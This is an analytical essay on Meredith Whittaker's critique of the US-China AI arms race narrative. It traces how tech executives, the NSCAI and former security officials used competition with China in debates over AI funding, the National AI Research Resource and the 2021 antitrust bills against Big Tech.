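# Meredith Whittaker's critique of the US-China AI arms race narrative

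## The race claim and Whittaker's first answer to it, 2017 to 2019

Meredith Whittaker is the president of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a policy research institute formerly at New York University. Since 2019 she has argued against the race claim, a common argument in the United States that the US and China are competing for AI supremacy and that the US must not slow down or it will lose. Her main objection is that this claim benefits the largest American technology firms by making any attempt to restrain them look like surrender.

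Much of the dispute concerns antitrust, the law against monopoly, which governments use to block mergers and break up firms. By 2019 several American politicians wanted to use it against Big Tech, the largest US technology firms, mainly Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders backed breaking up Facebook, and Joe Biden and Kamala Harris thought the idea worth considering, according to The Hill's *Sandberg says breaking up Facebook wouldn’t fix its problems*.

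### From Google to Signal

Whittaker spent 13 years at Google. She led product and engineering teams, founded the company's Open Research Group and co-founded M-Lab, which publishes measurements of internet performance, according to her biography at the AI Now Institute. A profile in Time traces her interest in AI to around 2013, when someone asked her to fund a machine-learning system that would predict genocides. She wanted to know how the system's builders would define a genocide, and what would happen if sloppy data skewed the results. Reading further, she concluded that this kind of AI needed quantities of data and computing power that only the richest tech companies had. She described those companies to Time as the winners of "the surveillance business model". So she had come to see AI as a matter of corporate power, a view that leads easily to asking who benefits when politicians treat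 those companies' growth as a national interest.

Towards the end of her time at Google, Whittaker helped lead mass staff protests over alleged sexual harassment at work and the company's AI work for the US military. The best-known military project was Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that applied computer vision to intelligence material. Google gave in to the protests and declined to renew the Maven contract. Whittaker still quit in 2019, saying the company had retaliated against her and forced her to drop her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating. She went on to advise Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, on the link between concentrated corporate power and harms from AI. She became president of Signal in 2022 and is still AI Now's chief advisor.

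Because Whittaker's argument concerns who gains from the race claim, her own interests are relevant too. She left Google in a dispute, later worked for an antitrust enforcer, and now runs an organisation that she describes as working within the tech industry and "against it". She is therefore not a neutral observer, though that doesn't make her wrong.

### How the race claim entered American debate

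In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Brookings summarises its targets as catching up on AI technology by 2020, achieving major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming a global leader by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, described the plan more bluntly at a conference in Washington. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that by 2025 the Chinese "will be better than us", and that by 2030 they would dominate the industry.

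People often cite those dates as Schmidt's own forecast. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented them that way, but Schmidt had said he was relaying the Chinese government's announcement. He gave his own guess later, in answer to an audience question. He assumed that the American lead would last through the next five years and that the two countries would then "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

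Paul Scharre of CNAS, the think tank that hosted the event, asked Schmidt what the country should do. Schmidt wanted a national strategy, more public money for research and easier immigration for scientists. He said Iran trained some of the world's best computer scientists, and he wanted them working for Alphabet and Google. He compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Washington into creating NASA, and added that the motive could be fear or leadership: "I don't care how we get there." He did not mention antitrust or looser regulation in that answer. Defense One reported that he disliked the phrase "arms race", partly because he thought defining AI as a weapon was limiting at best. In this early form, the race claim was an argument for public spending, though one that would have suited his company.

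Congress soon acted on the worry by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019. Its mandate was to advance AI for "the national security and defense needs of the United States", as the chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing later put it. The commission had $10 million and 15 members, and Schmidt chaired it. Its members included the heads of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's research arm and Google's cloud AI group, and a co-chief executive of Oracle. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) observed that Google in effect had two seats, months after its staff had forced it out of Maven, and predicted that the commission's conclusions would be agreeable to the existing technology sector. The commission's remit also covered ethics and the risks of military AI,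 but many of the members who would advise Congress on competition with China came from companies that stood to sell the technology they might recommend.

Facebook's executives meanwhile used competition with China as an argument against regulation. On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, testified to Congress after a data leak, and an Associated Press photographer caught his open notes. They included a prepared reply to the question of breaking up Facebook, which described American tech companies as an important asset for the country and added that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". According to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018), the reply was for use if a senator raised the subject. He made a similar point aloud about privacy, warning that rules requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling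 behind Chinese competitors", words the AI Now Institute later quoted.

Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made the break-up argument publicly in May 2019. According to CNBC's transcript, the interviewer asked whether Facebook was preparing for an antitrust battle, and Sandberg replied that she had been hearing something else in private meetings with both parties in Washington. People there worried about the size of American tech companies, but also about the size of Chinese ones, and about "the realization that those companies are not going to be broken up". She attributed these worries to unnamed legislators, so her account is hard to check. If she reported them accurately, the idea already had support in Congress that did not depend on Facebook saying it. Neither her remark nor Zuckerberg's note on a break-up mentioned AI. Both were about the size of companies, and they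 connect to the race claim only if one assumes that winning the race takes large companies.

Peter Thiel, an investor and a supporter of President Trump, called Google "treasonous" in July 2019 for allegedly working with the Chinese military instead of the American one, and asked the FBI and CIA to investigate. Su (2019) reported in *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China tech collaboration* that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin rejected the accusation, saying that he and Trump had met Google's chief executive and had found no evidence for it.

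Thiel returned to the subject in a New York Times op-ed on 1 August. "A.I. is a military technology," he wrote, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Peter Thiel blames Silicon Valley elitism for Google’s AI work with China*. Fox Business' *Peter Thiel* set out his grounds for alarm, which included the AI laboratory that Google had opened in Beijing in 2017 and a Chinese law of the same year on the sharing of research. He had interests of his own. The newspaper did not mention that he sat on Facebook's board, as a contributor complained in Slashdot's *NYT Publishes Anti-Google Rant, Doesn't Mention Author Is Facebook Board Member* (2019). He had also invested in Anduril, a defence start-up whose founder, Palmer Luckey, was calling for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race, according to The Intercept (2019).

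### Whittaker's remark to the New York Times

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published "The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley" that same August. He thought the companies' patriotism was for show. Some wanted government contracts, he wrote, while others were fighting regulation by painting China as a "red menace" (opening paragraph, reproduced in Benton Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*).

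In her three-sentence contribution, available on the AI Now Institute's website, Whittaker called the industry's talk about China "a really convenient narrative". She said that it drew on "nationalism and a red scare trope that has worked in the past" and that it implied "regulation, accountability and taking a pause to consider ethics" would work against "winning".

A convenient story is one that benefits somebody, and the evidence from Facebook is good on that point. Zuckerberg's notes are especially strong evidence because they were not meant for the public and because China appears in them as the answer to a question about breaking up his company. But a convenient story may be sincerely believed, and it may also be true, as when a maker of flu vaccine gains from an accurate warning that flu is coming. Roose introduced the quotation by saying, in his own words, that Whittaker saw the scaremongering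 as a tactical move "meant to deflect criticism", which is a charge about intent. The words he quoted from her make no claim about what the executives believed.

The historical remark, about a red scare, is the vaguest part. The term refers to the waves of fear of communism that followed both world wars, when Americans lost jobs and reputations over suspected sympathies. Whittaker said that the trope had worked, but not what it had achieved. It might help secure public money, and Schmidt was openly trying to use it that way with his Sputnik comparison. It might also make critics look disloyal, which is a different effect and needs different evidence. The plainest accusation of disloyalty in the summer of 2019 was Thiel's, against Google. That fits the idea of a red scare rather well, but it fits badly with the idea that Big Tech gains from one.

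Her last sentence carries most of the weight, since it describes how talk of China could turn into an argument against regulation. Spelled out, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China are in a race for AI supremacy that one of them will win.
2. The American side can win only if its largest companies stay large and move fast.
3. Regulation or a break-up would make those companies smaller or slower.
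4. China will not do the same to its own companies.
5. Therefore regulation or a break-up would help China to win.

Luckey and Thiel spoke as if the first premise were obvious. Zuckerberg's notes contain something like the second and third, and Sandberg supplied the fourth. None of them set out the whole chain, so "implies" was a well-chosen verb. An executive only has to mention China for the listener to infer the rest. Stating the argument in full also shows that Whittaker did not say which premise was false. Someone could accept her whole quotation and still think breaking up Google would be a mistake, because the third and fourth premises might be true no matter who profits from them.

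Some people without an obvious stake took the third premise seriously. Carnegie Endowment (2019), a think tank, argued that October that the scale of tech companies could be a military asset. Its example was JEDI, a cloud computing system that the Pentagon wanted for use on battlefields. The Pentagon had found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, and a break-up might leave it with none. But the example also supports the other side, because an army with two possible suppliers already has a monopoly problem, and Carnegie itself wanted the debate to weigh the risks of keeping the companies intact. Three sentences in a newspaper could hardly settle such a dispute, which depends on how a particular break-up would affect a particular capability.

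Other critics had challenged the first premise. In July, The Intercept complained that hardly anyone explained why Americans should want to beat China in a field that had helped the Chinese government build systems of social control. Whittaker objected instead to how companies used the race, and her objection would hold even if the race were worth winning.

She does not mention antitrust by name in the quotation either. A "pause to consider ethics" sounds closer to what Google's staff had demanded over Maven than to anything in Senator Warren's plans. The connection to break-ups comes from Roose, who wrote about companies trying to avoid them, and from the Facebook executives.

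### The AI Now 2019 Report

*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), published that December with Whittaker as one of its sixteen authors, discussed the "AI arms race". Much of the report was about people resisting AI systems, including tenants who opposed facial recognition in their housing and students who protested against tech companies' contracts with military and border agencies. In 2023, after Whittaker had moved to Signal, the AI Now Institute wrote that the report had flagged the arms race as a lens "gaining currency in public discourse" and had traced it mostly to the tech industry and the US defence establishment. By the institute's account, talk of a race had made both parties want more AI development, and had also served to resist calls for slower development and stronger protections.

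This went further than Whittaker's remark to Roose, which concerned only the industry. Including the defence establishment is more accurate, given who sat on the NSCAI, and better explains Thiel and Luckey, who wanted a more military AI industry and showed no interest in protecting Google. It does not cover people like Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination who belonged to neither group. He said in a televised debate late that year that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Foreign Policy (2019) objected to the arms-race framing in December but granted that Yang and the NSCAI were right about China's strengths in AI.

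## The full argument in Whittaker's essays of 2021

Whittaker's remark to Roose left out most of the reasons for her objection. She gave them in three essays in 2021, when she was a research professor at New York University and AI Now's faculty director. In March of that year Schmidt's commission, the NSCAI, published its 756-page final report, which gave critics an official version of the race claim to argue against.

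### Company and country

In May 2021, *China in Global Tech Discourse*, by Whittaker, Shazeda Ahmed and Amba Kak, launched an AI Now essay series on how people talk about Chinese technology. They criticised talk of an "AI arms race" for justifying the expansion of large companies' AI capabilities and for serving as a defence against anyone who calls for restraint or regulation. In 2019 Whittaker had mentioned only its use as a defence.

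They also explained that the defence works by equating AI, and the companies able to build it, with American national security, so that any check on an American company looks like permission for China to export "authoritarian social values". This is more precise than Whittaker's earlier remark about what the narrative "implies", because it identifies the mistake of treating a company's interests as the country's. The two may overlap a good deal without being identical, and somebody has to show the overlap in each case.

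The three wanted both Chinese and American actors to answer for violations of rights, and they complained that arguments over which state's technology does more harm usually end in "whataboutery". They added that treating China as a monolith hides the Chinese people who object, such as gig workers speaking out about their conditions and residents debating facial recognition in housing compounds. They did not discuss how far the Chinese government restrains its own technology companies, although Sheryl Sandberg's case against breaking up Facebook depended on this.

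Whittaker and colleagues said they wanted to separate "legitimate concerns from ungrounded bluster", so they accepted that some of the concerns are legitimate. But their essay was the introduction to a series, and they left later authors to separate the two.

### Who is free to check

That sorting requires expertise, and Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that the experts were not independent. She wrote that modern AI runs on data and computing power that a few large companies hold. Academics who want to do prestigious work need those resources, so the companies gain influence, the "capture" of the title, over what universities study and what the public learns about AI.

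Whittaker drew a comparison with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and helped punish scientists who dissented. She thought the tech industry, under growing pressure from regulators, was starting to sideline its critics in much the same way. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* listed some of the ties she described between industry and academia, including industry-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a federal funder of academic research, to define "fairness". It also noted that Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru a year earlier, after she criticised the company's work on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

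The parallel is imperfect, because Gebru went on to found her own institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, so there was at least one alternative to depending on the companies. But $3.7 million does not buy much of the computing that Whittaker was writing about. If she was right, many of the people best qualified to judge the race claim depended on companies that profit from it. Agreement among them would then be weaker evidence than it looks, even though their judgement could still be correct.

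### The three strategies and the NSCAI's report

Whittaker wrote her most direct attack on the race claim with Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor of the anthropology of science at Lancaster University. "The Myth of Artificial Intelligence", which appeared in The American Prospect (2021) that December, reviewed *The Age of AI*, a book by Schmidt, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's college of computing. The reviewers thought its intellectual contribution "marginal" and its politics important. They read it as a companion to the NSCAI's report, and said that book and report served Big Tech through three rhetorical strategies:

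1. They present Big Tech's AI and computing power as critical national infrastructure, on which research, government and the military all rely.
2. They propose "solutions" that enrich the companies and also pay for AI research at leading universities, which draws academics closer to the industry and discourages dissent.
3. They present the companies as too important to the national interest to regulate or break up.

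The order matters because the first two lead up to the third, protection from regulation, which Whittaker and Suchman considered the most important. Once a government accepts that private computing is infrastructure, it has a reason to pay for more of it. Once its laboratories and armed forces depend on what it has paid for, anything that harms the supplier also harms them.

Talk of infrastructure is easy to find in the NSCAI's report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that they "must win" the AI competition with China, and wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. They also called for secure digital infrastructure nationwide and shared access to cloud computing. The report's detailed research plan, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), advised civilian agencies to look first to commercial products they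 could adapt.

The "solutions" were expensive. Schmidt and Robert Work, the vice chair, asked for $40 billion to "expand and democratize" federal AI research and called it a modest down payment, with hundreds of billions to follow in the coming years. Under their research plan, Congress would double non-defence AI funding every year, from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion by fiscal 2026. They wanted about $35 billion more for making chips in the United States. As a precedent, they cited the interstate highway system, which cost $10 billion in 1956, or by their estimate about $96 billion in today's money. They wrote that it was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy", the use of public money and rules to build up a chosen industry.

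Most of the research funding would have gone first to federal science agencies, universities and individual researchers, rather than to the tech companies that Whittaker and Suchman said such proposals would "vastly enrich." NSCAI also wanted the Pentagon to quadruple its contracts with young technology firms within five years, and gave priority to subjects that private investors might neglect, including privacy and the testing of AI systems. Big Tech stood to gain indirectly, by renting computers to grant holders or hiring the graduates. Those gains could be large, but Whittaker and Suchman did not estimate them.

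The report is a poor example for the charge that mattered most to them, which was that Schmidt and his co-authors opposed restraint. Their evidence came from the book, which warns that attempts to halt AI would "cede the future" to others and calls tech whistleblowers "leakers and saboteurs". The NSCAI's commissioners wrote something quite different about the market. Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. The research plan warned that where a strategic industry lacks competition, one wrong bet by an incumbent can endanger the whole country's technological lead. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain* summarised the finding as a claim that consolidation of the AI industry threatens American competitiveness. The review does not mention this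 argument, which is close to what an antitrust lawyer would say.

The commissioners' remedies were mild compared with the problem they described. They proposed money, data and computing for newcomers, but nothing in the research plan would have restrained an incumbent. Someone who fears concentration may honestly prefer subsidies to a break-up, though one would also expect that preference from a commission with so many technology executives on it.

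The commission did take some care over conflicts of interest. Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on two chapters, including the one on research funding, according to VentureBeat. The commission's report did not list Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, among those who abstained, and he urged Congress to get moving at the meeting to approve the report. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce, rather than the companies, chose the commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) noted. The commissioners also said they did not want to copy China with a state-directed economy or a five-year plan, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

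### A private successor

The NSCAI, a temporary body, closed in October 2021. That month Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation that he paid for and staffed with much of the commission's leadership. Whittaker and Suchman called it a "shadow lobbying organization" that imitated the look of a government body.

Whittaker and Suchman emphasized that Schmidt said he had patterned the SCSP on the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which Nelson Rockefeller funded and Kissinger ran. By their account, that project had used fear of the Soviet Union to argue for a vast increase in military spending, and they suspected Schmidt of trying to do the same with China. This gave some substance to Whittaker's 2019 remark about a "red scare trope", because she and Suchman named a campaign, its backer and its aim, and relied on a comparison Schmidt had made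 himself.

The history proves less than they wanted it to. A rich man paid for the Rockefeller project and arms makers profited from the spending it recommended, but the Soviet Union really was a nuclear-armed rival. To establish that the campaign misled the country, the review would have to show that the spending exceeded what the threat required. It does not do this for the 1950s or for China.

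### The dispute over rented computing

To address concentration, the commission proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and students access to computing power and data. NSCAI presented it as a way to bridge the "compute divide" separating big companies and elite universities from everyone else. Congress had already created a task force to plan it, partly on the commission's earlier recommendation.

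On 1 October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) asked that task force to reconsider. Whittaker signed the comment with Kak, Sarah Myers West and Brittany Smith. Their main argument was that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing in the short or medium term, so the government would end up renting from the firms whose power it hoped to dilute.

The commission agreed with them about the renting. It had recommended public-private partnerships to avoid the start-up costs of a government-run data centre. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and a leading advocate of the plan, had told the journal Science that a purpose-built centre would be obsolete within a few years. The two sides disagreed about the effect of renting. Supporters expected it to let more people do AI research outside the companies. An opinion piece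 in The Hill, *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, even recommended the scheme as a way to keep those companies from dominating the field.

In an interview for FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Whittaker called the resource "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". This overstated the revenue involved. The commission had suggested starting at $30 million a year, less than a thousandth of the annual research budget it wanted by 2026, and even the hundreds of millions that the comment mentioned would have mattered little to Amazon. Her better point, in the same sentence, was that the scheme would make the companies' infrastructure "even more core to a national research agenda". Even small contracts can create dependence, and a government whose scientists all work on three companies' machines will hesitate to take drastic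 action against those companies.

In their comment, she and her co-signatories in effect proposed a different kind of AI research, which did not really compete with the plan. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, social researchers working inside federal agencies, and forums where people whom AI had harmed could influence its use. These may be good things to fund, but they would not help a computer scientist at a small university work with a large model.

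The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the scheme in early 2024. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported the familiar criticism that it meant investing taxpayers' money in Big Tech, and Myers West was again among the doubters. The gap the scheme was meant to close remains. Academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands, according to Stanford figures quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

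### Four questions

The essays tend to conflate four questions that are better treated separately: who gains from the race claim, who makes it, whether it has changed policy, and whether it is true.

Whittaker and her co-authors were strongest on who gains from the arms race narrative. They identified the beneficiaries and explained how money and protection would reach them, though they never quantified the benefit. They also did well on who makes the claim, naming Schmidt, Kissinger, technology executives and former security officials. But their account focuses heavily on the industry and makes elected politicians look rather passive, even though Congress created the NSCAI and helped choose its members.

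The essays showed much less about policy. The commission clearly influenced spending plans, since Congress acted on its idea for a research resource. Its influence also lasted, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the 2022 chip export controls partly to people who had worked there. But the essays' central charge was that the race claim protects companies from regulation, and the evidence in 2021 suggested otherwise. President Biden issued an order that July rejecting domestic monopoly as an answer to foreign monopolies, as Whittaker and her co-signatories reminded the task force. She and Suchman wrote that critics of Big Tech had won significant battles and that the Federal Trade Commission was growing bolder. People were certainly using China as an argument against antitrust, but the essays did not examine whether the argument worked on the antitrust bills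 then before Congress.

The three essays hardly discuss whether the claim is true. The review dismisses "the mythical specter of Chinese dominance" in half a sentence, and the comment to the task force says that "tech cold war" narratives lack robust evidence. Schmidt and Work had offered some evidence. They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. None of the essays addresses these points.

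The obvious objection is that Whittaker attacked the motives behind a claim without refuting the claim itself. The objection is correct but limited. Schmidt's investments don't affect where a chip factory is, and anyone can check its location without trusting him.

But other parts of the race claim are forecasts and judgements, such as that the United States "must win", that winning means leading in the largest systems, and that restraint would lose it the lead. Most listeners accept or reject these according to how far they trust the speaker. A speaker's interests are a fair reason to discount such testimony, and *The Steep Cost of Capture* gives a reason to discount any second opinion a listener might seek. Discounting the testimony can leave a listener uncertain about China again, but it cannot show that China is behind. Considering the speakers' interests also helps the commission on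 one point, because technology executives who signed a warning about concentration in their own industry were not obviously serving themselves.

One can also accept that the United States is in an AI race with China and still oppose protecting its dominant technology companies. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) accepts that the country must stay at the cutting edge of AI and cites the NSCAI as an expression of that consensus, but argues that public computing capacity and utility-style regulation would serve security better than unregulated national champions. Researchers at CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, similarly warned that letting the incumbents entrench themselves could leave the United States at a long-term disadvantage against China. Both arguments start from the need to compete with China, while the essays of 2021 did not try to argue on those terms.

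### What later AI progress changed

Whittaker and Suchman did not try because they thought the technology was much weaker than Schmidt and his co-authors claimed. AI systems were "brittle, systemically biased", they wrote, and the near-divine AI in *The Age of AI* bore no resemblance to anything companies were building. Their advice was therefore to "call the bluff", since it matters little who wins the AI race if the prize is mostly marketing.

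That estimate has not held up, and many claims about AI that sounded inflated in 2021 now sound cautious. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Whittaker's explanation of AI's progress has held up far better than her opinion of the results. She attributed the advances of the 2010s to data and computing power, with little help from new scientific ideas, and she put the word "advances" in quotation marks. Shah's *The steep cost of capture* (2025), a software engineer's response to the essay, argues that language models are useful precisely because they improve with more computing power, without theoretical breakthroughs. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 AI Now Institute report that cites Whittaker's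 essay, also grants that sheer scale brought substantial gains in performance. If scale works, owning the computers matters more than it did when she wrote, which makes her worry about concentration more pressing.

The list of owners needs correcting. Shah pointed out that people most associate language models with OpenAI, and that Anthropic and Mistral also assembled the computing, data and talent to build them. None of the three was an incumbent giant. The older firms have lost little, since start-ups pay Amazon or Microsoft to rent their machines, but the industry no longer consists only of a few monopolists with decades of private data.

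The objection to treating a company as if it were the country does not depend on how capable AI is. The AI Now Institute restated it in a later text, arguing that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive.

The phrase "mythical specter" is harder to defend. The Atlantic Council reported that Chinese open-source models grew from 1.2 per cent of global AI use at the end of 2024 to 30 per cent over the course of 2025, based on usage data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. American laboratories still released the most capable systems, but their lead was narrowing. One platform's traffic is a rough measure of global use, and a share of use is not dominance, but the growth is enough to show that the competition is real.

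Whittaker told FedScoop she recommended a pause in rapid development because of surveillance, bias and the concentration of power in a few for-profit companies. More capable systems make these concerns more pressing, but they also make it riskier to pause while a rival continues. In 2021 she did not weigh the concerns against that risk, because she saw little to lose by pausing.

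## AI Now's record of the race claim in antitrust and privacy debates, 2021 to 2023

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute published *US-China AI Race: AI Policy as Industrial Policy*, which discussed the antitrust bills that were before Congress in 2021. Whittaker's 2021 essays had not examined whether talk of China was affecting those bills. *US-China AI Race* argued that technology companies and their national security allies were using the race claim more and more deliberately to resist antitrust and privacy law and to win public money for large-scale AI. A timeline of statements and events from 2017 to 2023 accompanied the essay.

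The China essay was part of *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, a longer report by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West (2023). The report credits Whittaker, by then at Signal, and three other people with "research and editorial contributions". This credit covers the whole report, so it does not show how much of the China essay was hers. She is not the essay's author, but it cites two of her pieces from 2021 and shares their outlook.

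In the essay, the AI Now Institute also acknowledged the NSCAI's warning about concentration in the AI industry, which Whittaker and Suchman had passed over in their earlier work. The institute noted that the commission had blamed the cost of computing and a "brain drain" to a few Silicon Valley firms. It complained that later proposals kept the spending but did little about the concentration.

### Four bills and a white paper

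In June 2021, after a 16-month investigation of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple, the House Judiciary Committee approved four bills aimed at Big Tech. Sykes (2021), in *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills*, a guide for Congress by one of its research attorneys, called them the most comprehensive effort to date on competition in the digital economy. The best known, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, applied only to platforms that had at least 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 business users and that other businesses depended on to reach their customers. The platform's owner also needed annual sales or a market value above $600 billion. The drafters reportedly believed that only the four investigated companies met all the conditions.

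All four belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Bills Risk National Security, Tech-Funded Study Says* (2021). On 13 September the association published a white paper against the bills, written by the law firm King & Spalding. The table lists what each bill would have done and the main objection to it in CCIA's *National Security Issues Posed by House Antitrust Bills*.

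| Bill | What it would have done | CCIA's objection |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Stop platforms favouring their own products, as when Google Search promotes Google Maps | Foreign rivals could demand access to American platforms, and companies might hesitate to block malicious ones |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Stop platforms owning businesses that create a conflict of interest, such as Amazon's own-label goods on Amazon's marketplace | Companies would have to sell businesses, which foreign firms could buy cheaply |
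| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Stop platforms buying competitors or potential competitors | Foreign firms would face fewer rival bidders for American start-ups |
| ACCESS Act | Make platforms work with competing services and let users take their data elsewhere | American users' data could reach foreign companies |

The AI Now Institute wrongly wrote that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the Ending Platform Monopolies Act because of its restrictions on mergers, when CCIA was objecting to forced sales. That objection is more serious, because a forced sale needs a buyer and the antitrust bills would have kept the other large American tech companies from bidding.

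CCIA had a point about the asymmetry, because the thresholds covered four American companies and none of their Chinese competitors. Its argument about foreign buyers was weaker. It did not mention that the American government can already block foreign purchases of sensitive companies.

The white paper invoked an "innovation race with China" in its first sentence, but much of what followed had little to do with AI. Four of the six dangers it listed concerned stolen data, police access to information, foreign propaganda and hacking. Only at the end did CCIA argue about technological leadership. It said that economies of scale matter in technology, that the reach of American platforms was therefore a strategic advantage over China, and that the targeted companies were among the world's largest investors in research. To support the point about scale, it quoted the NSCAI's argument that more users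 supply more data, which improves the algorithms and attracts more users, until a few companies are entrenched. The commissioners had feared that those companies would be Chinese, but they had also warned about consolidation at home, which CCIA left out.

### The officials' letter and the argument about size

Two days after the white paper, twelve former national security officials wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House. They included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. According to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021), they argued that China was building up "national champion" companies, and that breaking up American giants while leaving Huawei and Alibaba alone could slow innovation. They asked Congress to study the security effects before going further.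 Such a delay can defeat a bill, because bills that have not passed expire when the two-year Congress ends.

Axios noticed that several signatories had joined the boards of organisations that worked for technology firms or took their money. Politico then looked into all twelve and, according to the AI Now Institute, found that every one had ties to organisations linked to or funded by Big Tech. Such ties can be as indirect as a seat on the board of a think tank that Google funds, so the finding doesn't show that the companies employed the officials.

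Coats had a closer connection to the campaign because he was an adviser at King & Spalding, the firm that wrote CCIA's white paper, according to The Western Journal's *Internet Watchdog Says Ex-Intelligence Community Officials Are Echoing Big Tech Talking Points*. CCIA promoted the letter on its website the day it appeared, in Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021). So the letter should not count as independent confirmation of the white paper, although Panetta and the others knew a lot about national security and may have been sincere.

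Five advocacy groups, including the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), replied to the House leaders in October and denied that monopolies protect national security. They pointed out that Apple made most of its products in China, and that Google had worked on a censored search engine for the Chinese market until employees and human rights groups objected. They added that the United States could never beat China on size, since a Chinese monopoly starts with more than a billion customers. They wrote that America's advantage lay in open competition and that protecting incumbents would forfeit it. They also thought that a handful of huge companies made easy targets for spies.

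Their boldest example was TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. They claimed it exists only because Facebook used its monopoly to kill Vine, an American video app. Nobody can know that, and Vine's own management may have contributed to its closure.

In February 2022, the think tank ITIF replied to the advocates that every American company that sells in China has to please Beijing, and that whether a firm serves national security is "independent of firm size" (ITIF, 2022). This is a fair reply to a list of misdeeds by large companies, but it also limits ITIF's own argument. If large firms are no more patriotic than small ones, the case for protecting them has to rest entirely on what their scale lets them do.

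The AI Now Institute cited several articles by Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, as examples of the economic argument against antitrust. Atkinson had written that China was overtaking the United States in innovation capacity, and he wanted a national agency to support advanced industries. Laskai and Foster (2024) made the case with less advocacy, writing that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon contribute disproportionately to the country's technological edge. The four companies fund a great deal of research, attract foreign talent and help bring new technology into national defence, so Laskai and Foster found the security community's worry about antitrust understandable.

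The institute did not really engage with this argument. It called arguments of this kind "cynically promoted by industry interests", which is a judgement about the promoters. Answering Atkinson would require asking whether each remedy reduces the research that matters. A ban on Google favouring its own maps would probably not affect its AI laboratories, but splitting a cloud business from the company that funds it might affect AI research. The four bills differed greatly in this respect, yet both CCIA and the institute wrote as if the same judgement had to apply to all of them.

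### What became of the bills

None of the four became law. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act went furthest. In January 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 to advance a Senate version sponsored by Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Chuck Grassley. The bill never reached the floor of either chamber, The Hill's *Big Tech bills left out of sweeping government spending bill* reported that December.

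The China argument changed the bill's wording. In *Prepared Statement by U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley* (2022), Grassley told the committee that an amendment addressed national security concerns by making clear that companies would not have to share data with "bad actors". The amendment also extended the bill to foreign companies, including the Chinese-owned TikTok. Sykes (2022) explained in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* that the new text covered any large platform whose owner had a billion monthly users worldwide, whatever its sales. A draft that Klobuchar released in May added an exemption where opening a platform to rivals would create a significant cybersecurity risk. These changes largely met CCIA's complaints about asymmetry and data without weakening the bill against most of the conduct it was meant to stop.

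It is harder to establish whether the argument also helped to defeat the bill. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022), based on 45 interviews with legislators, aides, lobbyists and others. The companies and their trade groups spent more than $100 million on lobbying in two years and $130 million on advertising. Google used former national security officials on its payroll to argue that the bills were dangerous. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator close to President Biden, said he sympathised with some of the companies' concerns, including about competitiveness with China.

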